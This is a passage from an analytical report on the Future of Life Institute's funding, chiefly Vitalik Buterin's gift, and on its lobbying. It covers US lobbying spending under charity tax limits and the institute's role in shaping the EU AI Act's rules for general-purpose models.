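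Bordelon called Buterin a cryptocurrency tycoon. FLI had called him a "cryptocurrency pioneer" in 2021, and its finances page now calls him a "computer programmer". All three descriptions are accurate, but "tycoon" suggests power and self-interest, "pioneer" suggests achievement, and "computer programmer" leaves out his fortune.

None of these objections is about what Buterin stood to gain. If an oil tycoon paid a think tank to oppose a carbon tax, the word "oil" would matter because the tax would cut his profits. To make the same argument about Buterin, a critic would have to show how licences for advanced AI would make Ethereum more valuable or otherwise benefit him. The words "crypto" and "tycoon" describe only the source and size of his wealth.

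Readers also had a recent reason to be wary of crypto money in the AI risk field. In the same month as Bordelon's article, a New York court sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been a major funder of work on AI risk, to 25 years in prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. But his crime isn't evidence against Buterin, who gave away tokens that strangers had sent him.

The article raises one fair question about the source of the money, which is how far FLI depended on a single donor. FLI counts more than 1,500 donations since its founding, but individual and new donors gave it only $85,000 in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of what it spent. A charity in that position might avoid offending its main donor. But Buterin has less influence than a donor who renews a grant each year, because he gave the money outright and cannot take it back. Tallinn, who has invested in AI companies and votes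 on FLI's board, is a stronger example of a possible conflict of interest.

### Would FLI's policies help the largest companies?

Mitchell's argument about licensing is an old one in economics. Complying with a rule often costs a small company about as much as a large one. If a licence required a $5 million audit, a company with sales of $10 billion would hardly notice the expense, but a start-up with $8 million in the bank could not afford it. Established companies may then welcome the rule because it keeps competitors out. Economists use the term regulatory capture for an industry bending regulation to its own benefit in this way.

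FLI's scheme partly avoids the problem because it applies to large training runs and to systems above a capability threshold. A company that can spend $100 million training a model can probably find $5 million for an audit. The start-up would need a licence only if it tried to build something comparable. This protection depends on where legislators set the threshold and whether they keep it there. A fixed limit on computing power would catch more small developers as computing gets cheaper.

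The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, run and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. FLI wanted models monitored after release, which is feasible when a company runs the model on its own computers but nearly impossible once thousands of strangers have copies. FLI's proposed limits on open publication would favour companies that sell access to closed models, whatever FLI's reasons for proposing them.

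The behaviour of the large companies only partly supports Mitchell's argument. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for a licensing agency in May 2023, as one would expect from her argument, since OpenAI was a leading seller of closed models. But Meta and IBM, two of the largest technology companies, published open models and led the lobbying against strict rules for advanced AI. The division was more between open and closed developers than between large and small companies, so her point is strongest if it is limited to sellers of closed models.

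The technology newsletter Platformer disputed the wider form of the argument in *The case for a little AI regulation*, published during the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023. It argued that not every safety rule amounts to regulatory capture, and pointed out that some challengers to the leading companies were also asking for government intervention. Their requests make it harder to explain support for regulation purely as a plan by the leaders to protect their position, though they don't prove that the rules would be good for competition.

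Mitchell's argument applies less well to FLI's later demands. A ban on superintelligence would most affect the companies that can afford to attempt it, the same companies that she argues would benefit from licensing. None of this depends on Buterin's gift. If licences entrench large companies, they would do so whether the charity that proposed them had $665.8 million or the $2.4 million that FLI had at the end of 2020.

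### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

The complaint about present harms was well established before anyone wrote about FLI's fund. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 *Nature* editorial that the AI Now Institute carries on its website, describes two ways talk of catastrophe can do damage. Fear of an all-powerful machine can encourage countries to race for AI, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulating the companies. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, while other communities have little say.

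The arms-race argument fits FLI poorly, because FLI campaigns for regulation and against the race. But a campaigner can't control how others use a warning, and a government that hears AI could be immensely powerful may decide it must have the technology before its rivals. The argument about who gets heard applies to FLI more directly, since FLI chose which risks to put before legislators and could afford to keep doing so.

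This objection does depend partly on money. Researchers who study biased hiring software can publish a paper and hope that a senator's aide reads it, while a charity with a large reserve can hire policy staff, buy advertising and pay other organisations to work on its subject for years. The better-funded subject then has an advantage in competing for legislators' time, even if the other harm is more certain. But a frightening claim about superintelligence may also lead a committee to take up AI for the first time, and its members may then deal with biased software as well.

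### How much influence does money buy?

Mitchell's argument about lawmakers doesn't depend on FLI having bad motives. Most legislators cannot judge technical claims about AI themselves, so they rely on people who come to explain them. Money affects who comes, how often they come and how well prepared they are, so a wealthy group can gain influence without having better evidence than anyone else.

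She had already taken a side on FLI's claims, having argued against Tegmark in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 on whether AI poses an existential threat. Whether people see FLI's money as a way of warning legislators or misleading them will depend on whether they think the threat is real or exaggerated. Her argument holds in either case if it is that legislators should not have to depend on whoever can pay to explain a subject to them, even when that person is right.

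Stated that way, the objection applies to many groups besides FLI. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* cites a count by OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, of 460 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023, nearly triple the previous year's number. They included leading corporations and trade associations. Lawmakers and lobbyists attributed the lack of progress on AI regulation bills to the industry's campaign.

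Representative Ted Lieu's change of mind shows why influence is hard to measure. In 2023 Lieu, a California Democrat, said that advanced AI had "freaked out" even him, and he called for regulation. By 2024 he was co-chair of the House task force on AI and unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on advanced models. He told Politico that he would need to know what the threat was before he could legislate. The industry's lobbying had grown between those statements, so his change of mind could be an example of what Mitchell feared, though with the industry's money behind it. He may also simply have found the evidence too thin. Lieu has a degree in computer science, which is unusual among legislators, so his case is a weak test of an argument about those who don't know the technology.

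The presence of FLI grantees among the advisers to the US AI Safety Institute is also weak evidence of influence. FLI has funded academic research on AI safety since 2015, so a government office looking for experts in the field would have been likely to pick some of its grantees even without a request from FLI. The institute could not write laws or issue licences, and its consortium of outside advisers had more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. To show that FLI's grants had bought influence there, a critic would need to identify advice that a grantee gave because of FLI's money and a decision that resulted from it.

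## What has the institute spent on influencing Washington?

FLI spent $180,000 lobbying Congress in 2023, according to *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024). That was about 1 per cent of FLI's spending that year and less than 0.03 per cent of the booked value of Buterin's gift. The figure covers only lobbying in the narrow legal sense, which US law caps for charities. FLI has spent far more on advertising and grants, which the cap barely affects.

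### Federal lobbying since 2020

FLI had lobbyists in Washington before it received its large cryptocurrency gift. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists eight bills from an early lobbying engagement. The oldest became law in December 2020, five months before the gift.

| Bills | Subject |
|---|---|
| H.R. 133 | The federal budget for 2021 |
| H.R. 4505, H.R. 8256, S. 4664, S. 2321 | Yearly budgets for the Commerce and Justice departments and the science agencies, 2022 to 2024 |
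| S. 1260, H.R. 4521 | Senate and House plans to fund technology research and compete with China |
| H.R. 4346 | The law that came out of those plans, now called the CHIPS and Science Act |

These bills are mostly about science funding. The yearly budget bills fund the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. FLI was probably asking for research funds or work on standards, which are much less contentious than licences and bans.

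ProPublica names three lobbyists for this work, all former congressional aides. One, Liz Albertine, had been chief of staff to Rosa DeLauro, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee in 2021 and 2022. Another, Tony Samp, had advised Senator Martin Heinrich. Samp now heads the AI policy practice at the law firm DLA Piper, so DLA Piper was probably the firm FLI had hired.

In 2023 FLI hired another law firm, Dentons, and paid it $201,122 for "Strategic And Lobbying Consulting", according to Siviq's *Dentons US LLP*. ProPublica shows that Dentons registered to lobby on "artificial intelligence policy issues", with no mention of budgets. The new subject fits FLI's shift that year to campaigning for licences.

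FLI therefore paid Dentons alone more than the $180,000 that Bordelon gives for all its lobbying that year. The earlier lobbyists were apparently still working too, since S. 2321 dates from July 2023. Part of the Dentons fee may have been for strategic advice, which lobbying reports can omit, and filers round their figures to the nearest $10,000. ProPublica also warns that some organisations report spending that doesn't belong in these filings, and that small amounts need not appear. The $180,000 is a fair but inexact guide to the scale of FLI's lobbying.

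Congress.wiki, which compiles lobbying filings, lists a total of about $450,000 for Dentons's work for FLI through March 2026. Spread evenly from July 2023, this is roughly $164,000 a year. But the site does not list FLI's earlier lobbyists, so its count may start later than July 2023. If it covers only the five quarters from January 2025, the rate was $360,000 a year, still less than 1 per cent of FLI's 2025 spending. A second firm, BG Advocacy of Los Angeles, registered FLI as a client in February 2026, and any fees it earns would be additional.

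### Why the ceiling is $1 million

Ben Cumming, FLI's spokesman, told Bordelon that FLI could spend no more than $1 million a year on lobbying because it is a 501(c)(3) charity. Not every such charity has a limit in dollars. By default, lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, and the law does not say how much is substantial. Section 501(h) of the tax code lets most public charities choose a numerical limit instead. The limit depends on how much the charity spends on its charitable purposes each year:

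- 20 per cent of the first $500,000
- 15 per cent of the next $500,000
- 10 per cent of the next $500,000
- 5 per cent of everything above that, until the total allowance reaches $1 million

The first $1.5 million of spending yields an allowance of $225,000. At 5 per cent, it takes another $15.5 million of spending to earn the remaining $775,000, so a charity reaches the ceiling when it spends $17 million. Applying the formula to the total spending in FLI's tax returns and its 2025 audit gives these limits:

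| Year | Total spending ($ million) | Lobbying limit | Limit as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5 | $94,000 | 20% |
| 2021 | 16.1 | $953,000 | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 379.0 | $1,000,000 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 16.3 | $966,000 | 5.9% |
| 2024 | 17.4 | $1,000,000 | 5.7% |
| 2025 | 46.2 | $1,000,000 | 2.2% |

The 2023 figure may be too high because it counts the $6.5 million that apparently went to Lightcone. Without that transfer, the limit would have been about $640,000, still well above the lobbying spending Bordelon reported.

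Cumming's statement implies that FLI chose the numerical test under section 501(h), since the default test contains no such figure. That inference is reasonable but unconfirmed, because he did not say so expressly and ProPublica's summary omits Schedule C, the part of the tax return where a charity records the choice.

If FLI did choose it, that only partly supports the size objection. Buterin's gift paid for the growth that raised FLI's lobbying allowance from $94,000 to about $1 million, but the allowance stops rising at that point. Even if FLI had spent ten times as much overall in 2025, it would not have been allowed to spend more on lobbying. A charity that exceeds its limit owes a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and one that goes far over it for several years can lose its exemption.

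FLI could not easily avoid the limit by setting up more charities. If the directors of one charity have enough votes on another's board to control its decisions about legislation, tax law treats the two as a group with a single limit. The boards of FLI, Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation overlapped enough in 2022 that the three charities would share one $1 million limit.

The tax limit includes the time FLI's own employees spend lobbying and any lobbying of state legislatures, neither of which would appear in a federal filing by Dentons. FLI may therefore have used more of its allowance than the law firm's fees suggest.

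### Staff, testimony and grants

FLI has relied on both employees and outside firms for its US policy work. According to ProPublica, Jared Brown, then its director of US and international policy, earned $124,136 in 2021, nearly all the wages FLI paid that year, excluding Aguirre's. In 2024 Landon Klein, the director of US policy, earned $186,436, more than the total lobbying spending Bordelon reported for 2023.

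Only part of a policy director's work counts as lobbying. Time spent emailing a senator's aide to ask for support for a bill counts, but publishing a paper that weighs the arguments on the bill fairly and fully generally does not, even if the paper concludes that Congress should pass it. Testimony that a committee requests in writing is also exempt. Tegmark spoke at the Senate's AI forum in 2023 by invitation, so his call for a licensing system probably used none of FLI's lobbying allowance, even though he was addressing senators who could vote to enact it.

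Grants can support policy work on a larger scale. A grant to another charity counts towards FLI's limit if FLI earmarks it for lobbying, but a grant for research or general support normally does not, even if the recipient lobbies with other money.

Kindora lists $2,470,096 that FLI sent through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to Encode, Tarbell, two other groups and university research on nuclear war, but does not show how much went to Encode. FLI also gave $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists to study how AI affects global risk. The Federation regularly writes proposals for Congress and federal agencies. FLI gave the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence $1.5 million for general support.

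Encode lobbies Congress in its own name, so its lobbying doesn't appear under FLI in the lobbying register. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* lists $90,000 across three filings. The filings don't show that FLI's money paid for the lobbying, and Encode may have other donors. But a grant that covers a group's rent and salaries can free up its other money for work the grant doesn't fund.

The stated purposes of the grants are a poor guide to how much went to advocacy. Apart from one grant for work on the EU AI Act, only two on Kindora's list include advocacy in their stated purpose, and they total $60,000. One went to the Future Society, a policy group, and the other to Future Coalition, which received $25,000 to promote "human-centered" AI. The much larger grants for research and general support could also fund reports and meetings that affect legislation, but they could just as easily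 fund work that never reaches legislators.

Funding several groups can make a view seem more widespread than it is. A legislator's aide might hear similar arguments from two organisations without knowing that they share a funder. FLI could choose groups that already agreed with it, so it would not have to tell them what to say. Encode, for example, signed the joint letter on licensing with FLI in October 2023, before FLI's 2024 grant through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That grant therefore did not create the agreement, but it may have helped Encode argue for the shared position more often.

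FLI's grants more than tripled in 2025. The audit does not name the recipients, so it does not show how much went to American policy groups, laboratory research, or conservation.

### Advertising and the limit on public appeals

Marketing spending has grown fastest. The Future of Life Institute's accounts show that it spent $960,938 on marketing and communications in 2023 and $1,861,938 in 2024. It spent $5,794,889 in 2025, according to its latest audit. Marketing accounted for 42 per cent of the increase in the institute's non-grant spending that year. Spending on travel and events doubled to $1.7 million.

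These totals cover every country where FLI works. The accounts do not divide them by campaign, so they give no separate cost for "Protect What's Human", an American advertising campaign, or for publicity around the 2025 statement on superintelligence. They also cannot show how many people saw the material or changed their minds because of it.

Under section 501(h), a charity may spend only a quarter of its lobbying allowance, or at most $250,000 a year, on urging people to contact their legislators about specific legislation. An advert that warns parents about chatbots does not usually count towards this limit, but it does if it also names a bill and gives a senator's telephone number. In the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill, a paid advert in the mass media can count even if it only takes a side on the subject and mentions the bill.

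The lower limit was about 4 per cent of FLI's marketing budget in 2025. If FLI chose the 501(h) test and kept within it, at least 95 per cent of that budget paid for something other than direct appeals to the public about legislation. That spending can still matter politically. A voter who has seen months of adverts about dangerous AI may write to a senator without being asked, and the senator may expect such letters.

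FLI spent $17.6 million on its own programmes in 2025, excluding grants and general administration. The amount those programmes spent directly on influencing Washington must have been less, because the total includes work in Europe and non-policy projects. The lobbying fees are far below this upper bound. Critics who cite only the lobbying filings will understate FLI's effort, but treating its whole budget as lobbying would overstate it by much more.

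### A possible way round the ceiling

Another organisation could lobby without FLI's ceiling. The 2025 audit shows that Future of Life Action and Research, on whose board Aguirre sits, owed FLI $2,883 for shared costs at the end of the year. The audit does not give the organisation's tax status or spending, and the year-end debt is weak evidence of its annual budget.

Its tax status matters because a charity can work alongside a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of non-profit that may lobby without a fixed limit but whose donors cannot deduct their gifts. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, is a 501(c)(4) that does much of the lobbying, while its foundation is a charity that takes deductible gifts. FLI must limit its adverts urging people to phone their senators, but Future of Life Action and Research could run them without a fixed limit if it is a 501(c)(4). If it is another charity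 with the same directors, it would probably have to share FLI's limit.

FLI could not spend its whole reserve on lobbying, even through a 501(c)(4). When a charity gives such an organisation a grant that is not restricted to charitable work, the recipient's lobbying can count against the charity's own limit. New donations from individuals would not count against it. Tallinn said on a podcast in November 2023 that he would focus on regulation and on educating lawmakers, and might help to hire lobbyists. He could pay for that with his own money, outside FLI's limit.

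### Has the money changed any US law?

The long fight over state AI laws is a useful test of FLI's influence, because FLI had a clear position and Congress voted. AI companies wanted Congress to override state rules (known as pre-emption), and FLI opposed this without meaningful federal protections.

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, backed a provision to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* links that defeat to the executive order President Trump signed in December, after Congress had failed to act. Trump wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 state ones, according to the blog of the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group (WLF, 2026). An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so supporters of pre-emption still needed Congress.

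The Senate vote suited FLI but is weak evidence of its influence. State attorneys general and Republican governors, who had their own powers to protect, had also opposed the provision. With 99 senators on one side, no single organisation could have decided the result on the day. FLI may have helped earlier, while senators were still deciding, but the lobbying filings cannot show this because Dentons described the subject of its lobbying only as AI policy issues, which could mean pre-emption, licensing or something else.

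The attempt resumed in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set up a national framework for AI. WLF argued that pre-emption would need a compromise between the parties even with all three branches of government involved. This suggests that Senate rules are a simpler explanation for the delay than FLI's money. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a determined minority can block a change that the president and the industry both want.

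The industry had many more people working on the question. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports Public Citizen's count of 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, more than a quarter of all registered federal lobbyists. Most of the 3,570 worked for corporate interests. Congress had still not passed pre-emption by June 2026, which shows that a large lobbying force does not guarantee a law. The same caution applies to claims that FLI's money has bought influence or that its campaigning has worked.

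FLI's own proposals are a harder test of its influence, because they require Congress to act. Its early lobbyists worked on the bill that became the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, but chip makers and universities also wanted that law, and it would very likely have passed without FLI. Licensing had fewer powerful supporters. FLI backed a scheme like the one from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley in 2023, but after three years of lobbying and advertising, Congress has not enacted it. The Sanders and Casar bills are also weak evidence of influence, since legislators can introduce bills that have no prospect of passing, and both men could have reached their views without FLI.

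## What has it done in Brussels, and with what effect?

FLI has a better claim to have changed the law in Europe than in the United States. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, such as GPT-4, which people can use for many tasks. The first draft hardly covered these models. FLI asked for such duties before ChatGPT existed, and the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) calls the Act a milestone that "we helped shape". In a paper addressed to the next European Commission, the Future of Life Institute (2024) claimed "a central role" in discussions of how the Act treats risks from AI.

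### A small office

FLI opened its Brussels office in mid-2021, as negotiations on the Act were starting. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, had joined in May, the same month as Buterin's gift. FLI had therefore probably begun recruiting him before it had the money. By November 2022 the office had three people, according to a Politico report retold by NEWS.am.

The Transparency Register, the EU's register of lobbyists, lists more than 17,000 organisations, according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* FLI spent €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, including salaries and fees to a consultancy, Dentons Global Advisors, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend*, a fact-checking page that draws on FLI's register entry. The team had barely grown in two years, with six people filling the equivalent of 3.25 full-time posts. None of them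 had a European Parliament pass when Longterm Wiki checked in March 2026, though lobbyists without one can still visit by appointment. Google had 15 passes in 2023, according to Social Europe.

The €446,619 was worth about $480,000, which was 3 per cent of FLI's total spending in 2024 and slightly more than its total spending in 2020. Buterin's gift therefore probably made it much easier to keep a Brussels office open, but running the office for a year cost less than a thousandth of the gift.

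Since September 2021, organisations that describe themselves as non-commercial have not had to declare their lobbying budget, as LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) explains. FLI gave its costs voluntarily, in a box for extra information, which is to its credit. But because of the exemption, the register has no compulsory yearly figures that would show how fast FLI's European lobbying grew after the gift.

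The figure is also hard to compare with the $180,000 that Bordelon reported for Washington in 2023, because the EU defines lobbying more broadly and includes position papers and events. Under that definition, most of the salary of FLI's director of US policy would count toward the Washington total too, so the larger European figure doesn't show that FLI lobbied harder in Brussels.

Meeting records also have gaps. Until early 2025, only about 400 senior Commission officials had to disclose their meetings with lobbyists. The Commission then extended the rule to around 1,500, Euronews (2025) reported. The AI Act was negotiated under the narrower rule, and much of the bargaining was between diplomats from national governments, whose meetings the Commission does not publish. A low count of Commission meetings would therefore be weak evidence of how much access FLI had.

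FLI also gave The Future Society a grant to work on the Act. For 2023, The Future Society declared four lobbyists, equivalent to two full-time posts, but no costs, and LobbyFacts lists seven high-level meetings with the Commission. As with Encode in Washington, the register does not show how much of this work FLI's grant paid for.

FLI has done very little in Germany. It joined the federal parliament's lobbying register in January 2022, and the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) names Brakel, Tegmark and Anna Hehir as its lobbyists. For 2025 FLI declared spending of €0 and 0.00 full-time posts. An earlier version of the entry gives 0.08 of a post for 2024, or about four weeks' work. FLI describes occasional events and direct meetings with politicians. Its one specific aim is a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that operate outside meaningful human control and set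 limits on the rest. Unlike FLI's finances page, the German entry names Lightcone as FLI's main donor.

### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The Commission drafts EU laws. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament then each adopt their own version, and negotiators from all three agree on a final text in meetings called trilogues. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Council adopted its position in December 2022, the Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, and the negotiators reached a deal in December 2023.

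The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Software for ranking job applicants counted as high-risk and had to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter had to meet almost none. This left a gap for models with no single purpose, such as GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares fitting such systems into the law to putting a square peg into a round hole. If a small company built a hiring tool on GPT-3, that company had to show that the tool met the requirements, though only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model.

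FLI submitted its first comments, the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, in August 2021. FLI asked the EU to take account of future risks and used GPT-3's tendency to associate Muslims with violence as an example. In November, the Council circulated a draft that named general-purpose systems but largely exempted them.

Tegmark spoke against the exemption at a hearing in the European Parliament on 21 March 2022. He wanted general-purpose systems to meet the Act's standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022). FLI published draft articles the same month in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022). These would require a developer to assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks, enter its system in an EU database, and pass an inspection by an independent body before selling it.

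FLI's main argument was commercial. European companies were building products on mostly American models whose risks they could not fully understand, and FLI wanted the models' developers to share the responsibility. Inspecting a model once would also cost less than having hundreds of companies that used it each inspect it. This was a shrewd argument to make to European politicians, who were already worried about dependence on American and Chinese technology, and it didn't require them to believe that AI might wipe out humanity.

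FLI credited Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, with an earlier version of its proposal, and cited similar concerns from ALLAI, a Dutch group that promotes responsible AI. In May, FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) repeated the draft articles. By June the Council's text had an article on general-purpose systems, but Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Risto Uuk of FLI argued in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022) that it still did not deal with the harms.

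OpenAI was lobbying for the opposite result. Its representatives, worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, met Commission officials in June 2022. In September the company sent officials an unpublished paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", according to The Verge Today.

The Council's final position applied the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that companies might use for high-risk purposes. It left the Commission to decide later how this would work, and excused developers who ruled out all high-risk uses in good faith. The Parliament's tougher version required developers of foundation models, the large models that others build products on, to test for risks, control the quality of their data and register their models.

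For the trilogues, the Future of Life Institute (2023) asked that the definition of general-purpose AI cover both foundation models and systems that generate text or images. It also wanted developers to run bank-style "know-your-customer" checks on who was using their models. Other groups were pressing the negotiators at the same time. AlgorithmWatch (2023), a German group that studies automated decisions, published recommendations from a workshop of academics and campaigners. Stanford researchers proposed separate tiers of duties for different models, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024).

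The Act nearly lost its rules for foundation models in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy wanted to replace binding duties with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. Two start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had been pressing their governments, and Mistral had hired Cédric O, a former French minister with good access to President Macron. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) also lists the large American companies, LAION (a German non-profit that favours open models) and Macron's own lobbying for open-source developers as influences on the Act.

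The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* called an exemption for foundation models "a dangerous misstep" and dismissed voluntary codes as a weak substitute for law. The Parliament's negotiators refused to give up binding rules, and the December deal kept them, divided into two tiers. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and summarise their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this second tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

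### How much of this was FLI's doing?

ChatGPT, the most obvious rival explanation, came too late to account for the Council's position. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and within months general-purpose AI was widely known among European politicians. The ministers adopted their position in December, but their ambassadors had agreed the text on 18 November. The Mozilla Foundation was already calling the question "hotly debated" when its examples were still GPT-3 and the image generators DALL·E and Stable Diffusion.

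The Politico report from that November is the best evidence that FLI's lobbying was effective. Most people it quoted or described thought so, and it credited FLI with influence on some of the most disputed parts of the Act. Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and praised their legal and technical expertise, though he found them "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". Zenner worked on the Act every day and had no obvious reason to flatter a small charity. But Voss had proposed similar rules himself, so FLI may have supplied arguments to people who already agreed with it.

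The similarities between the Council's text and FLI's are weaker evidence of FLI's influence than they look. The Council's definition of a general-purpose system has nearly the same list of functions as FLI's, from speech recognition to translation, but the Council had already used that list in its draft of November 2021, so FLI seems to have copied it from the Council. The Council's new rules are also in Articles 4a to 4c, the numbers FLI had used, but any new rules placed after Article 4 would have received those numbers.

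ChatGPT helps to explain why the Parliament wrote detailed duties for foundation models in 2023. By then, members had seen what the models could do, and voters were asking about them. It would be hard to credit FLI's three-person office with this change. FLI was also not the only group with a claim to credit in the last fight, in November 2023, over whether to exempt foundation models from the act. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists the defeat of the exemption among ControlAI's achievements. The members of the Parliament who had a vote could have held out against the exemption without either group.

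A comparison of FLI's requests from 2022 and 2023 with the final Act shows how far its influence went.

| What FLI asked for | What the Act contains |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose AI | Yes, in two tiers |
| Inspection by an independent body before sale | No; developers test their own models |
| Cybersecurity standards for every general-purpose system | Only for models with systemic risk |
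| Registration of every system in an EU database | No; the Commission lists only models with systemic risk |
| Checks on customers | No |
| Power for the Commission to add whole new high-risk sectors | No |
| A ban on manipulation that goes beyond "subliminal" methods and covers harm to society | Partly; it covers deliberate manipulation and deception, but not harm to society at large |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes |

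FLI got the principle it wanted but lost most of the stricter measures, including independent inspection, the one closest to the licensing scheme it later proposed in Washington. Even the partial win on manipulation had another sponsor, Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led the Parliament's work on the Act. It is fair to say that FLI "helped shape" the Act, but harder to defend the claim that it played "a central role", except perhaps before ChatGPT, when few groups were working on the subject and a small team with good lawyers could make more difference.

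Some of FLI's sharpest critics wanted the same rules. In April 2023 Sarah Myers West of AI Now and Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, helped lead a policy brief that opposed exempting the developers of general-purpose AI. The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 other signatories, and the AI Now Institute published the brief's argument that the Act had to cover a wide range of these systems to be future-proof. These critics took this position because they were concerned about bias and other present harms. FLI's money therefore supported a policy that people with quite different priorities also favoured, so the Act is a poor example of a rich charity bending a law towards its own concerns.

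The Act also gives only mixed support to the argument that FLI's policies favour large companies. Google and Microsoft opposed FLI's position in 2022 and lost, and OpenAI lobbied against high-risk status for its model. Mistral, a much smaller company with open models, also opposed binding rules.

### What do the watchdogs object to?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, has written mainly about industry. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, accuses Big Tech of a "covert defanging" of the AI Act. The group's later report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, claims that the same companies weakened the code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the Act. It quotes a confidential paper in which Meta attacked a draft of the code as "regulatory overreach".

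The watchdogs complain about secrecy and privileged access. FLI published its main proposals under its own name, whereas OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 was unpublished, and FLI disclosed its costs when the rules did not require it to. Whether FLI had privileged access is harder to judge. Tegmark addressed a parliamentary hearing, which many groups never get to do, but the hearing was public.

FLI also runs a website with news and analysis of the AI Act. Most lobbying groups offer nothing closely comparable to its AI Act Explorer, a page for navigating the law's text. FLI identifies itself as the site's owner, but a reader who arrives from a search engine to look up an article of the Act might not notice that a campaigner for stricter rules maintains it. FLI also states on the site that it "works closely with leading AI developers to prepare its policy positions". It takes no money from those companies,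 but a watchdog concerned about industry's access to lawmakers could reasonably ask what the developers contribute to FLI's positions.

The more common European criticism of FLI has been of its ideas and associates. Politico's 2022 report mentioned fears that FLI drew attention to unlikely threats, and described its ties to Musk and effective altruism as a reputational problem. The report mentioned Buterin only in a list of backers. By then the Brussels office had been running for over a year on a budget that his gift had greatly increased, but critics there were more bothered by Musk, who had given far less.

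### Since the Act passed

Before the general-purpose rules started to apply in August 2025, the argument moved to the code of practice. Fortune (2025) reported that in March, lawmakers who had helped to shape the Act feared that the Commission would weaken the Act's rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. The US government complained to the Commission about the draft code in April. The Commission missed its legal deadline of 2 May and published the code in July. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused.

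FLI has kept publishing its newsletter and guidance on the Act during this period, and its staff still brief politicians. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* describes a meeting with members of the European Parliament at which Uuk predicted that in four years "managerial skills will no longer be required". Few economists would state this so flatly. Melanie Mitchell's worry about lawmakers who depend on others to explain the technology applies to forecasts like this, regardless of how much money the speaker's employer has.

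In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay parts of the Act. Politico's *The EU promised to lead on regulating artificial intelligence* (2025) attributed the proposal to pressure from the United States and technology companies. The amendments took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. They also banned AI tools that produce intimate images of people without their consent. FLI had run a similar campaign against deepfakes in 2024, but it concentrated on American law, and many other groups wanted such a ban.

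The postponed duties cover software used in hiring, credit and policing, where critics such as Margaret Mitchell say AI is already doing harm. The duties for general-purpose models, which FLI had defended for four years, stayed in force.

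## Does it matter who gave the money?

People distrust the source of a charity's money for three main reasons. The giver may profit from the policies the charity promotes. The giver may control what the charity says, even without a profit motive. Or the money may be dirty, as when a museum accepts a donation from a fraudster whose victims want their money back. Any one of these would be a serious objection to FLI. Bordelon's article did not claim that any of them applied to Buterin.

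### What could Buterin gain?

Buterin's fortune comes from ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, so a financial motive would probably have to involve ether's price. A limit on AI training could have affected that price in 2021, when Ethereum depended on "miners" who ran graphics chips. AI companies also use these chips to train models, so a limit might have left more for the miners. But cheaper chips would have helped miners much more than people who owned ether, and Ethereum gave up mining in September 2022, before FLI began to campaign for licences.

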